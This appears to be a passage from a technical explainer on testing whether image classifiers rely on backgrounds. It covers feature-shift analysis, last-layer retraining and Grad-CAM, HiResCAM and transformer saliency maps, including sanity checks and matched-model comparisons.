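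Le and colleagues repeated the retraining in 2025 with ResNet-18, a smaller network. One of the t-SNE plots that they read as a sign of the background's impact comes from this network, and in it the images within each class cluster by background. Accuracy on the worst combination was 46% with the original head and 82% with a new head on the same features. Both classifiers have the same t-SNE plot, so it is the accuracy figures, not the plot, that show the original classifier relied heavily on the background.

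A classifier may still rely partly on the shortcut after its head is retrained. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced the gain on Waterbirds, from 72.9% to 92.6%, and then tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in that collection have a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones do. Retraining the head raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%.

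The new head gave zero weight to 96% of the features. Among those it kept, the researchers found some that responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and to the patch when there was one. They concluded that retraining had not eliminated the shortcut. That is plausible, but their evidence is activation heatmaps, which they concede may be inaccurate. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret on this point. After retraining, the network was more accurate with a patch than without one on both diagnoses, but a leftover "patch means benign" rule should have made it less accurate on malignant lesions. The researchers had also pasted the patches onto the malignant images, which may have affected the result.

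### Cues that take up more of the features than their role suggests

Embedding plots mostly show whatever accounts for the largest differences between images' features, which may not be what the network depends on most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether the two match in networks whose task they controlled completely.

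In the simplest experiment, a small network received lists of 32 zeros and ones and had to answer two questions about each: whether a particular entry was 1 (easy) and whether the sum of four other entries was odd (hard). After training, it answered both perfectly on new lists. Yet *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), found that the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, and the hard answer for only about 5%.

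The 2024 study also changed the features directly. The researchers estimated how the features differed between lists where the answer to one question was "yes" and lists where it was "no", then added multiples of that difference to each list's features. This flipped every answer to that question, and changed answers to the other question only when the multiple was very large. The hard answers took up less of the variance than the easy ones, but flipped after much smaller changes.

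Plots of these networks would mislead anyone who judged importance by eye. The first two principal components separated the lists by the easy answer and showed almost no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still answered the easy question perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. t-SNE showed both answers, but when the network had four easy questions to answer as well as the hard one, the hard answer became difficult to spot unless one already knew which points to compare. So if the background seems to make no difference in a plot, that is poor evidence that the classifier ignores it.

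The imbalance arises partly because networks learn easy cues first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard question first, the gap narrowed. Cues that were common in the training data also took up more variance than rare ones. Scenery is common and often easy to recognise from colour or texture, so it may take up too much of a classifier's features, but the experiments on images give only mixed support for this. Convolutional networks without a ResNet's shortcut connections favoured colour, the easiest property to learn. ResNets learned colour first but favoured shape when the image contained a single object. When the image contained other objects too, they favoured colour and texture.

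These experiments show that variance is a poor measure of a cue's role, but they don't show that the role of backgrounds is small. The networks had to report both answers, so both cues mattered by design, whereas a bird classifier doesn't have to report the background.

One of them even gives a good reason to test for reliance when the features shift a lot. The researchers trained new classifiers on the existing features to predict a label that the easy and hard cues predicted equally well. When both cues were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied more on the easy one. If scenery dominates a network's features, a head trained on data in which scenery predicts the label may well come to depend on it.

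### Linking the shift to the decision

The test needs paired photographs, their features just before the head, and the head's weights. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the original's features from those of the altered version to get Δ. The researcher then computes (*w*<sub>c</sub> − *w*<sub>k</sub>) · Δ for every class *k* other than *c*, the class the network predicted for the original. This is the change in *c*'s lead over *k*. Adding it to the old lead gives the new lead, and the smallest new lead is the new margin.

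The margin has to account for every rival class because the closest one can change. Suppose a network scores a photograph 7 for "duck", 6 for "goose" and 3 for "sparrow", and a forest background changes the scores to 6, 4 and 5. The margin stays at 1 because the sparrow is now the closest rival, and the duck's lead over it has fallen from 4 to 1. Comparing the duck only with the goose would suggest an improvement, since that lead grows from 1 to 2.

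With a linear head, these projections must match the network's logits for the altered photograph, apart from rounding, so they can't reveal any reliance that the logits don't already show. A mismatch usually means that the features came from the wrong layer or that someone rescaled them for the plot. The projections are still useful for judging the plot, because they show how much of each shift the head responds to. A scatter plot of shift length against change in margin makes the comparison easy. If the images that moved furthest are not the ones whose margins changed most, distance in feature space is a poor guide to the background's effect.

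The researcher can then remove a background direction from the features and measure again. The average shift from water to land over one set of pairs, rescaled to length 1, gives a direction *u*. For each image in a second set, the researcher replaces the features *z* with

*z* − (*u* · (*z* − *m*)) *u*

where *m* is the average of the features over all images. Every image then has the same value along *u*, and its other components stay as they were. If a new background now changes the margins much less than before, the head was getting information about the background through *u*.

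Removing one direction can leave part of the effect in place. In the three-feature network, suppose the average shift is (0, −6, 8), so that *u* is (0, −0.6, 0.8). Removing *u* fully cancels a shift in exactly that direction. But if a duck's shift is (0, −6, 0), its margin still falls by about 0.77, compared with 1.2 before, so the removal eliminates just over a third of the effect. Removing the second and third most common directions of shift as well would show whether the effect keeps shrinking.

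Removal can also damage information about the object, so the researcher has to check that the network still recognises birds when the scenery gives no clue. Removing a random direction with similar variance gives a baseline for the damage. The skin images show that the two kinds of information can overlap. In their 2025 study, Le and colleagues pruned a network's connections to remove the parts that detect patches, using training data that left out all the benign lesions with patches. Accuracy on malignant lesions without patches fell from 57% to 49%.

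In the same study, the researchers tried a cruder removal by setting to zero the head's weights on features whose heatmaps lay mostly on the patch. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch, the worst group, rose only from 37% to 40%. The network may also have used the patch through features with mixed heatmaps, or the heatmaps may have picked out the wrong features. The small effect doesn't show that the network ignored the patch, and the 20-point difference in accuracy between malignant lesions with and without a patch suggests that the network used it.

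Lampinen and colleagues (2025) raise the related concern that an experiment can confirm that one cue matters and still miss others, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools such as PCA, which favour cues that account for much of the variance. A very strong intervention can also mask the other cues and make the chosen one look like the only cause. Keeping the intervention about as large as the changes that real backgrounds produce reduces this risk.

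### What a linear probe can add

A linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of the features, can show that the background is available to the head, but even that result needs a baseline. Lampinen and colleagues could read their easy cue from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, because the random layers had not destroyed it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then gave it a new head for images with a digit in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half. The new head told coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy, although the layers beneath it had never been trained on clothes. Accuracy was 61.4% for cars and trucks. Anyone claiming that training taught a network to encode scenery should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy, or on one trained on data with no link between scenery and label.

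A classifier can rely on the background even when the probe's weights are perpendicular to the head's, so finding that they are perpendicular does not show that the classifier ignores the background. Suppose a network has two features. The first is *x* + *s*, where *x* measures how much the bird looks like a waterbird and *s* is 1 over water and 0 over land. The second is *x*. A probe can recover *s* exactly by subtracting the second feature from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). If the head's margin weights are (1, 1), which are perpendicular to the probe's, the margin is 2*x* + *s*. Moving a duck from a pond to a forest then lowers its margin by 1.

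Removing the probe's direction from these features would not change any margin, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the background didn't matter. The paired photographs lead to the correct conclusion, because moving the duck to the forest shifts the features by (−1, 0), and removing that direction leaves a margin that depends only on the bird. The direction to remove should therefore come from measured shifts wherever paired images exist.

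A failed probe provides only limited evidence. If the average features are the same on water and on land, with the same birds on both, then a linear head's average logits are also the same. The logits for individual images may still change, with the changes cancelling out in the average, and a linear probe can miss information that a more complicated one would find. The 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues gives the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system could therefore use information that no simple probe could read. Practical networks are unlikely to work this way, partly because such calculations are very slow.

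### Features from earlier layers

The geometry above applies only to features that feed directly into the head. Earlier features pass through nonlinear layers first, so no single set of weights converts a shift in them into a change in margin. For example, a later unit might output zero until its input exceeds 5 and then output the excess. Shifting its input from 0 to 4 would not change its output, but shifting it from 5 to 6 would raise the output by 1. The same change of background can therefore affect the margin for one bird and not for another, even if it moves both birds' early features by the same amount in the same direction.

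For very small shifts, the gradient of the margin with respect to the early features can take the place of the weight difference. But the gradient differs from image to image, and a whole new background is rarely a small shift. It is more reliable to change the early features and let the rest of the network compute the logits. Replacing all of a layer's features with those from the altered photograph usually adds no information, because the network then produces the altered photograph's logits. The researcher therefore has to limit the replacement to part of the features, such as their component along a background direction or the features at positions away from the bird.

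The choice of layer also affects how prominent a cue looks. In the networks that favoured colour, Lampinen and colleagues found a strong bias towards it in the layer that averages over positions and a weaker one just before the output. The direction of a change matters even at the start of the network, where the features are the pixels themselves. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) reports an experiment with synthetic data in which flipping a network's answer took a much smaller change along the one informative direction than along any other.

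## Making and reading a Grad-CAM map

Unlike an embedding plot, Grad-CAM takes the head into account, so it should better show what a decision depends on. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it to mark the regions of a photograph that support a chosen class, without changing or retraining the network (*Grad-CAM*, 2016). How well it does this depends on which layers come after the activation maps. Even an accurate map can mislead someone who compares it with a map of another photograph.

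### From activation maps to a heatmap

The researcher first picks a class *c* and a convolutional layer, usually the last one, which in ResNet-50 has 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 cells. The software runs the photograph through the network and computes the gradient of the class's logit, *y*<sub>c</sub>, with respect to the value in every cell. If *A*<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> is the value in row *i* and column *j* of map *k*, its gradient is the rate at which the logit changes as that value increases. Selvaraju and colleagues use the logit rather than the class's probability because the probability also depends on the scores of all the other classes.

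Grad-CAM then averages the gradient over the cells of each map to get one weight per map:

α<sub>k</sub> = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>ij</sub> ∂*y*<sub>c</sub>/∂*A*<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>

where *Z* is the number of cells, 49 in this case. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the results cell by cell:

*S*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub> *A*<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>

The grid *S* has positive values where there is evidence for the class and negative values where there is evidence against it. Grad-CAM replaces the negative values with zero. The software then enlarges the 7 by 7 grid to the size of the photograph, blending the values between cell centres, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. It usually colours low values blue and high values red.

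Making a Grad-CAM map takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Hiding patches of the photograph one after another and recording how the score changes takes many more passes.

### How the settings change the picture

Grad-CAM can produce a map for any class, even one that the network gives almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the two animals, although the network gave both classes probabilities below 10<sup>−15</sup>. The researchers took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust. It also means that a vivid heatmap is not evidence that the network gives the class a high probability.

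Selvaraju and colleagues recommend computing the map from the last convolutional layer because it responds to whole object parts and still retains information about their position. In VGG-16, maps from progressively earlier layers located the object less accurately. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from earlier groups of layers, which use finer grids, failed to pick out the cat or the dog in the example image. A diffuse map may therefore be due to the choice of layer, and two maps are comparable only if they come from the same layer.

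*Grid size.* For a photograph 224 pixels wide, each of ResNet-50's 7 by 7 cells covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A small bird may occupy only three or four cells, each of which also contains some background. Enlarging the grid blurs the map further. If only one interior cell has a positive score, blending spreads that score 16 pixels beyond each edge of the cell's square, and about 44% of the enlarged map's total score falls outside it. A measure of the score outside the bird's outline counts this spillover as background, so a difference of a few percentage points between two photographs means little.

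Software usually rescales each Grad-CAM map separately, so a colour stands for a fraction of that map's own maximum. Suppose the hottest cell on a duck is 10 and the cells on the pond are 2. In a copy with a new background, the hottest cell on the duck falls to 4 and the background cells stay at 2. After rescaling, the background rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and looks much warmer, although it contributes as much as before. The change comes from weaker evidence on the duck, perhaps because an image generator blurred its feathers. The share of heat outside the duck's outline rises for the same reason. Using one colour scale for both maps and printing the raw totals for object and background prevents this mistake.

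A standard Grad-CAM map doesn't show evidence against a class. If a forest lowers the "waterbird" logit, the map colours it the same blue as a patch that has no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped negative values because these probably belong to other classes. They supported the choice by testing how well the maps located objects, and the error rate was 59.65% without the negative values and 74.98% with them. But the error fell slightly further, to 58.19%, when they ignored the signs of the gradients. Such a map can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, so success at locating objects is a poor guide to whether a map describes the network correctly. Selvaraju and colleagues also propose a second map, made with the gradients' signs reversed, that highlights the regions counting against a class. Plotting *S* with one colour for positive values and another for negative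 ones shows both kinds of evidence in a single picture.

### When the new background changes the predicted class

Many programs explain the predicted class by default. This is a problem when a new background changes the prediction, because the two maps then explain the scores of different classes. *Concept Regions Matter* shows several such pairs, made with its own saliency method for CLIP. CLIP correctly classifies a barn spider in one photograph but labels it a crab when the background is a beach, and the heat moves from the spider to the beach. It labels a car standing in water a "ship", and the heat moves to the water and sky. The beach picture contains no crab, so it is unsurprising that the evidence for "crab" lies in the background, but this second map does not show whether the score for "barn spider" depended on the background.

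To see how much the choice of class matters, suppose a network has two classes, the cells of its signed map sum exactly to the logit, and replacing a pond with a forest leaves the cells on the duck unchanged.

| Background | Class explained | Duck cells | Scenery cells | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond | waterbird | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Pond | landbird | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Forest | waterbird | 5 | 0 | 5 |
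| Forest | landbird | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The prediction changes from "waterbird" to "landbird". If each map is made for the predicted class, the scenery's share of the heat rises from 29% (2/7) to 83% (5/6). If both maps are made for "waterbird", it falls from 29% to zero. Two researchers using the same network and photographs could therefore report opposite shifts in attention, one toward the background and the other away from it.

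Maps for both classes on both photographs avoid the confusion, but a map of the difference between the two logits is more compact. Making it only requires taking the gradient of one logit minus the other. For the pond, this map gives 4 on the duck and 1 on the scenery, and for the forest it gives 4 and −5. The margin of "waterbird" drops from 5 to −1, and all of the change is in the scenery cells. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) tried maps that contrast a class with its rivals and found that they changed the result, for example by adding detail to the highlights on a picture of pad thai and rice.

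### What averaging the gradient can get wrong

Grad-CAM gives each activation map a single weight, but later layers may use parts of the same map differently. For example, a network might have one activation map of 2 by 2 cells and a head with a separate weight for each cell. The head's weights, which are also the gradients, are 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row. The activations are 1 in the top row and 4 in the bottom row.

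| Cells | Gradient | Activation | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The logit is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, and changing the bottom cells would not affect it. But Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and multiplies the whole map by that average, which makes the bottom row four times as hot as the top. If the software then rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, the top row appears completely cold, even though it produced the entire logit.

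HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies gradient and activation in each cell before adding up the maps:

*H*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> (∂*y*<sub>c</sub>/∂*A*<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>) *A*<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>

In the example, the HiResCAM map's values add up to the logit. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM correctly shows which cells raised the logit in any convolutional network whose last activation maps feed directly into a single fully connected layer. The proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers.

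Draelos and Carin measured Grad-CAM's error on 1,449 photographs of everyday objects, using two networks that meet this condition. Its maps differed from the networks' actual computation for all 20 kinds of object. Online workers who compared 250 pairs of maps judged Grad-CAM's highlights larger and rounder than HiResCAM's for most kinds of object, and more focused on the object. That focus can hide a network's reliance on the background. In one photograph, Grad-CAM suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had contributed too. Grad-CAM can also wrongly suggest that a network relies on irrelevant areas. On chest scans, it suggested that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM placed the evidence in the lungs.

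As Draelos and Carin argue, nobody should judge a saliency map by how well it covers the object. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks rather than the train, so it scores badly on that test.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network could not use the bottom 24% of an image, and they tested it on two sets of 100 images. For the first set they joined strips of two real photographs, and for the second they used an image generator to make pictures of two animals, one above the other. In Grad-CAM's maps, the strength of the blocked band averaged 22.7% of the strength of the whole map in the first set and 21.6% in the second. Six related methods scored between 18.5% and 55.8%, and HiResCAM scored 0 on both sets.

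These percentages compare square roots of summed squares, so they aren't shares of the heat. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49%, and a score of 22% means that about 5% of the summed squares lie in the band. Grad-CAM therefore put most of its heat in the part of the image the network could use, but it should have put none in the band. The researchers also proved that the error isn't limited to their trained network. In a simple network with random weights, more than 20 filters and a head that ignores the lower half of the maps, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image isn't blank.

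### Networks in which averaging does no harm

Grad-CAM has a good defence in the case of ResNet-50. Because its head uses only the average of each activation map, the logit is

*y*<sub>c</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>c,k</sub> · (1/49) Σ<sub>ij</sub> *A*<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub> + *b*<sub>c</sub>

The gradient for map *k* is *w*<sub>c,k</sub>/49 in all 49 cells, so averaging over the cells gives the same value. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps in this case. Class activation mapping (CAM), an older method that multiplies each activation map by its weight in the head, also produces this map. The same holds for other networks that end this way, such as GoogLeNet and DenseNet.

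For such a network, the cells of the signed map *S* and the constant *b*<sub>c</sub> add up to the logit. If the cells add up to 6.5 and *b*<sub>c</sub> is 0.5, the logit is 7. The map therefore shows exactly how much each cell contributed, which no embedding plot can do. The values no longer add up to the logit once the software has dropped the negative ones or rescaled the map.

Neither set of experiments tested Grad-CAM on a network of this kind. Draelos and Carin removed the averaging over cells from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, because the methods could not have differed with it in place. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a network modelled on VGG16, which has three fully connected layers, and named ResNet-like networks as a subject for future theoretical work. The blocked band would be impossible in ResNet-50, because its head gives a feature map the same weight in every position.

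Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the cells of each map. This is sure not to distort the result only for the maps that the network itself averages, which in ResNet-50 are the outputs of the last block of layers. A researcher who wants a finer map might use an earlier layer with 14 by 14 cells, but several nonlinear layers lie between that layer and the logit, so the gradient varies from cell to cell and averaging it can distort the result.

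### A cell sees more than its patch

We can know exactly how much each cell contributed and still not know which pixels were responsible. A cell's *receptive field* is the part of the photograph that can affect its value, and it is much larger than the square that the software colours. Every 3 by 3 filter widens the field by twice the spacing of the grid it is applied to. In ResNet-50's last layers, that spacing is 32 pixels, so one filter adds 64 pixels. Over all the layers, the receptive field grows to more than 400 pixels wide, wider than the photograph. Pixels near the centre of the field usually have the most influence, but the heatmap doesn't show how much came from further away.

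A heatmap confined to a duck can therefore hide reliance on the water around it. Conversely, a cell just beside the duck may respond to the duck's outline. The software will then colour the water, so heat on the background doesn't prove that the network relies on the background.

Receptive fields also explain the fault that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in HiResCAM. Their network's last activation maps have 14 rows of cells, and the researchers cut off the bottom nine. The software draws the remaining five over roughly the top 88 rows of pixels, but these cells respond to pixels as far down as row 170. The 82 rows in between, about 37% of the image, can change the output, but HiResCAM gives them no heat.

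Paired photographs make this leakage measurable in ResNet-50. Suppose replacing the pond with a forest lowers the "waterbird" logit from 7.0 to 5.5. The changes in the signed map must then add up to −1.5. Suppose −0.6 of that is in scenery cells and −0.9 is in cells entirely inside the duck's outline. If the duck's pixels are identical in both photographs, the −0.9 also comes from the scenery, because the receptive fields of the duck's cells extend into it. In an ordinary heatmap, that part of the pond's influence would appear to come from the duck.

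Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with maps made by hiding patches of the photograph and recording the change in the classifier's score. Across 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the regions identically. This agreement is weak, though better than that of three older methods, whose correlations ranged from 0.168 to 0.220. Hiding patches also has faults, so not all of the disagreement is due to errors in Grad-CAM.

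### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no activation maps in the usual sense. The widely used ViT-B/16 cuts a 224-pixel photograph into 196 patches and represents each patch by a *token*, a list of 768 numbers. It adds a class token that does not represent any patch. In each of its 12 layers, an operation called attention mixes information from all the tokens into each token. The head then uses only the class token.

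To apply Grad-CAM, researchers arrange the patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and treat the values at each of the 768 positions in a token's list of numbers as an activation map. But the tokens change several times within each layer, and there is more than one sensible way to compute the weights. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six places within a layer to take the maps from and two sources for the gradient, the patch tokens or the class token. Over 12 layers, that makes 144 possible maps for the same photograph and class. For a photograph of a terrier, some of these maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost like a negative of the dog. A researcher could therefore find a map to support the conclusion that the classifier relies on the background, or the conclusion that it doesn't.

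The usual advice to choose the last layer also fails. After the last layer, the patch tokens no longer affect the class token, so their gradients are zero and the map can be nearly blank. In earlier layers, the patch tokens do affect the class token, but attention has already mixed information from across the photograph into them. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* used the outputs of attention layers as maps and found that good results were rare. Its examples came from whichever layers happened to give a coherent picture for each photograph.

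Few papers discuss these choices openly. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 either justified the adaptation or cited earlier work that had applied Grad-CAM to transformers. The count covers a few large publishers and is based on what papers cite, so some of the 101 may have used a reasonable version without describing it. Even then, readers can't tell which of the many possible maps they are seeing. A usable caption names the layer, the place within it, the source of the gradient and the class.

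Some researchers plot attention instead. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes one common map, which shows the class token's attention to each patch in the last layer. This map is the same for every class, so it can't separate the evidence for "waterbird" from the evidence for "landbird". Newer methods combine attention with gradients to get a different map for each class.

### CLIP and the wording of the caption

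CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a duck". It computes a list of features *z* for the photograph and a list *t* for each caption, and picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity:

similarity = *z* · *t* / (‖*z*‖ ‖*t*‖)

A saliency map for CLIP explains the image's match with one particular caption. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, on the same photograph, the map highlights a person's hands for the word "holding" and the legs for "standing". Anyone comparing two backgrounds has to use the same caption for both and report it.

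Because each similarity is divided by ‖*z*‖, a busy background that lengthens *z* in a direction unrelated to any of the captions shrinks every similarity by the same factor. The score for "duck" falls, but the order of the captions stays the same. A lower similarity with one caption is therefore weak evidence that the decision was affected, and the comparison should also include the similarities with rival captions.

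Most versions of CLIP use a vision transformer, so Grad-CAM again fails on the last layer. Zhao and colleagues took the layer before it and got maps with scattered highlights in unrelated places. Plain attention maps had the opposite problem, with nearly all the weight on a few patches. Their own method, Grad-ECLIP, works inside the last attention layer and gives patch *i* the score

*H*<sub>i</sub> = max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>i</sub> *v*<sub>ik</sub>)

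Here *v*<sub>ik</sub> is the *k*-th number that the patch can pass to the class token, *w*<sub>k</sub> is the gradient of the similarity with respect to the *k*-th number that the class token receives, and λ<sub>i</sub> measures how well the patch matches what the class token responds to. For λ<sub>i</sub>, Zhao and colleagues use match scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 instead of the natural choice, CLIP's own attention weights, because those weights are so concentrated. This produces fuller maps, but a patch that had almost no attention weight in CLIP can receive a sizeable one here, much like the bottom row in the 2 by 2 example.

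Zhao and colleagues tested Grad-ECLIP on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They deleted pixels in order of heat, 0.5% at a time, and checked how quickly CLIP's accuracy fell. They also ran the test in reverse, adding the hottest pixels first. On the two tests combined, Grad-ECLIP did better than all the methods they compared it with. This is good evidence that its hottest regions matter to CLIP, but the result is an average over many photographs, so it doesn't show that a faint glow on the background of a single photograph marks something CLIP relied on.

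The defence of Grad-CAM does not apply to the versions of CLIP that use a ResNet-50 to process the photograph, because they replace the final averaging with an attention layer. The weight of each cell then depends on the photograph, and the cells of a Grad-CAM map no longer add up to the score.

### Removing patches from a transformer

A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so a researcher can also leave out a patch and run the network again. Unlike painting the patch grey, this doesn't add a grey square that the network may react to. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) removes each of the 196 patch tokens in turn and records how much the probability of the correct class falls. It then divides the average effect of the patches outside a box drawn around the object by the average effect of those inside, and interprets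 a ratio above 1 as a sign that the network relies on something other than the object.

The method measures real changes in the output, without choosing a layer or averaging a gradient. It can still miss reliance on a background, because a background usually fills many patches that carry the same information. Suppose a photograph has 80 patches of water, and any ten of them are enough to push the network towards "waterbird". Removing any one patch leaves 79, so the probability stays the same and all 80 patches score zero. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out such interactions between patches. Removing all 80 patches together would reveal the network's reliance on the water.

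## Checking that a saliency map reflects what the model learned

Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for any convolutional network, even an untrained one with random weights. A sensible-looking heatmap may therefore reflect the photograph rather than anything the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrated this with an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output closely resembled the maps from several popular saliency methods, and its lines often fell on the parts of the object that a viewer would expect a classifier to use.

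Researchers have two main controls for this. They can replace the network's learned weights with random ones and see whether the map changes, or they can compare maps from networks that learned different things from nearly the same images.

### Replacing the learned weights

The researcher first makes a map from the trained network, then replaces the weights of the head with random numbers, makes the map again for the same photograph and class, and measures how similar the two maps are. The researcher repeats this down through the network, randomizing one more block of layers each time, until no learned weights remain. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the network learned.

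Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Grad-CAM passed, as did the plain gradient, which measures how strongly the class score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because it produced nearly the same picture however many weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, failed for the same reason.

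Grad-CAM's result is less clear than this summary suggests. One of the measures was SSIM, which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are smooth enlargements of a coarse grid, which may keep SSIM high even when the hot spot moves. Comparing the coarse grid's signed values is probably safer.

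*Integrated gradients* gave a mixed result. It averages the gradient along a path from a reference image, usually black, to the photograph, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. The outline of the bird was still visible in the map after several blocks were randomised, but the signs of the scores changed so much that the rank correlation between old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because of the multiplication. In a picture of a white digit on black, every black pixel has the value zero and so scores zero whatever its gradient, which leaves the digit visible even if the gradients are noise.

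Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels instead of the weights, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. These networks could only guess on new images. Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected, but Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

### What a pass or a failure means

A method can fail the randomisation test because of the images used. In a picture that contains only a handwritten digit, a correct map covers the digit, and a random network may also respond mainly to the digit. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) therefore uses tasks in which a trained network should rely on only part of the picture. In one, two ImageNet objects appear side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determines the label. In the paper's examples, Guided Backprop highlighted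 both objects for a random ResNet-18 but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. Photographs with plenty of scenery are likewise better for testing a method that will be used on backgrounds, because a bird that fills the frame leaves little room for the map to change.

Another difficulty is that random weights do not erase everything the network does. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) randomised single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 logits before and after were clearly correlated. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, so much of the signal bypassed the random weights. An accurate map should therefore change little. Even without skip connections, strong activations tend to stay influential. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another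 of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to the next unit after randomisation.

Noisy maps, however, do very well on the randomisation test, because SSIM is close to zero for two unrelated noisy images. A method that returned random dots would therefore beat an accurate one. Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with one that replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and recorded how the network's output fell. On that test, Guided Backprop, which fails the randomisation test, beat the plain gradient, which passes it. Blurring is also flawed, because it produces images unlike the training data, but the disagreement supports Binder and colleagues' advice to use the randomisation test only as a yes-or-no check and never to rank methods by how much their maps change.

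*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs. One repeats the measurement over many samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other randomises all the weights at once and compares how complex the two maps are instead of how similar. *REPEAT* (2024) explains that a random network should give a scattered map and a trained network a more concentrated one. But if a trained network relies on the background, such as water that fills most of the photograph, the correct map is also spread out, and this version of the test would give that map a worse score.

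A map can't describe what a network learned unless it depends on the learned weights, so passing the test is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong. A program that used the weights only to start a random number generator would pass with a high score. Grad-CAM also passes, yet in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues it highlighted a band of pixels that could not affect the output. The test also provides little information about most methods in use. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation.

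### Comparing matched models

A random network lacks everything the trained one learned, so comparing their maps can't show whether a map responds to one particular cue. A better test uses *matched models*, two networks trained the same way except that the cue predicts the label in only one network's training data.

For backgrounds, the researcher might train several networks with different random seeds on the ordinary Waterbirds training set, and several more on a version in which each kind of bird is over water half the time. The researcher then changes the backgrounds of some test images to confirm that the first group relies on scenery much more than the second. Next, the researcher makes maps from all the networks for the same test photographs, with the same class, layer and colour scale. A method that can detect this reliance should show clearly more heat on the scenery for the first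 group, and the difference should exceed the variation between seeds.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used this design on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They tested whether a network had learned the cue by adding it to images that the network had placed in other classes and counting how many moved to the cue's class. A network counted as reliant if more than 85% moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. They then compared the maps of the reliant and normal networks on images that contained the cue. If the maps were very similar, the method risked false alarms, because the normal network's map would also suggest that it relied on the cue. They concluded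 that gradients, integrated gradients and two related methods were prone to false alarms.

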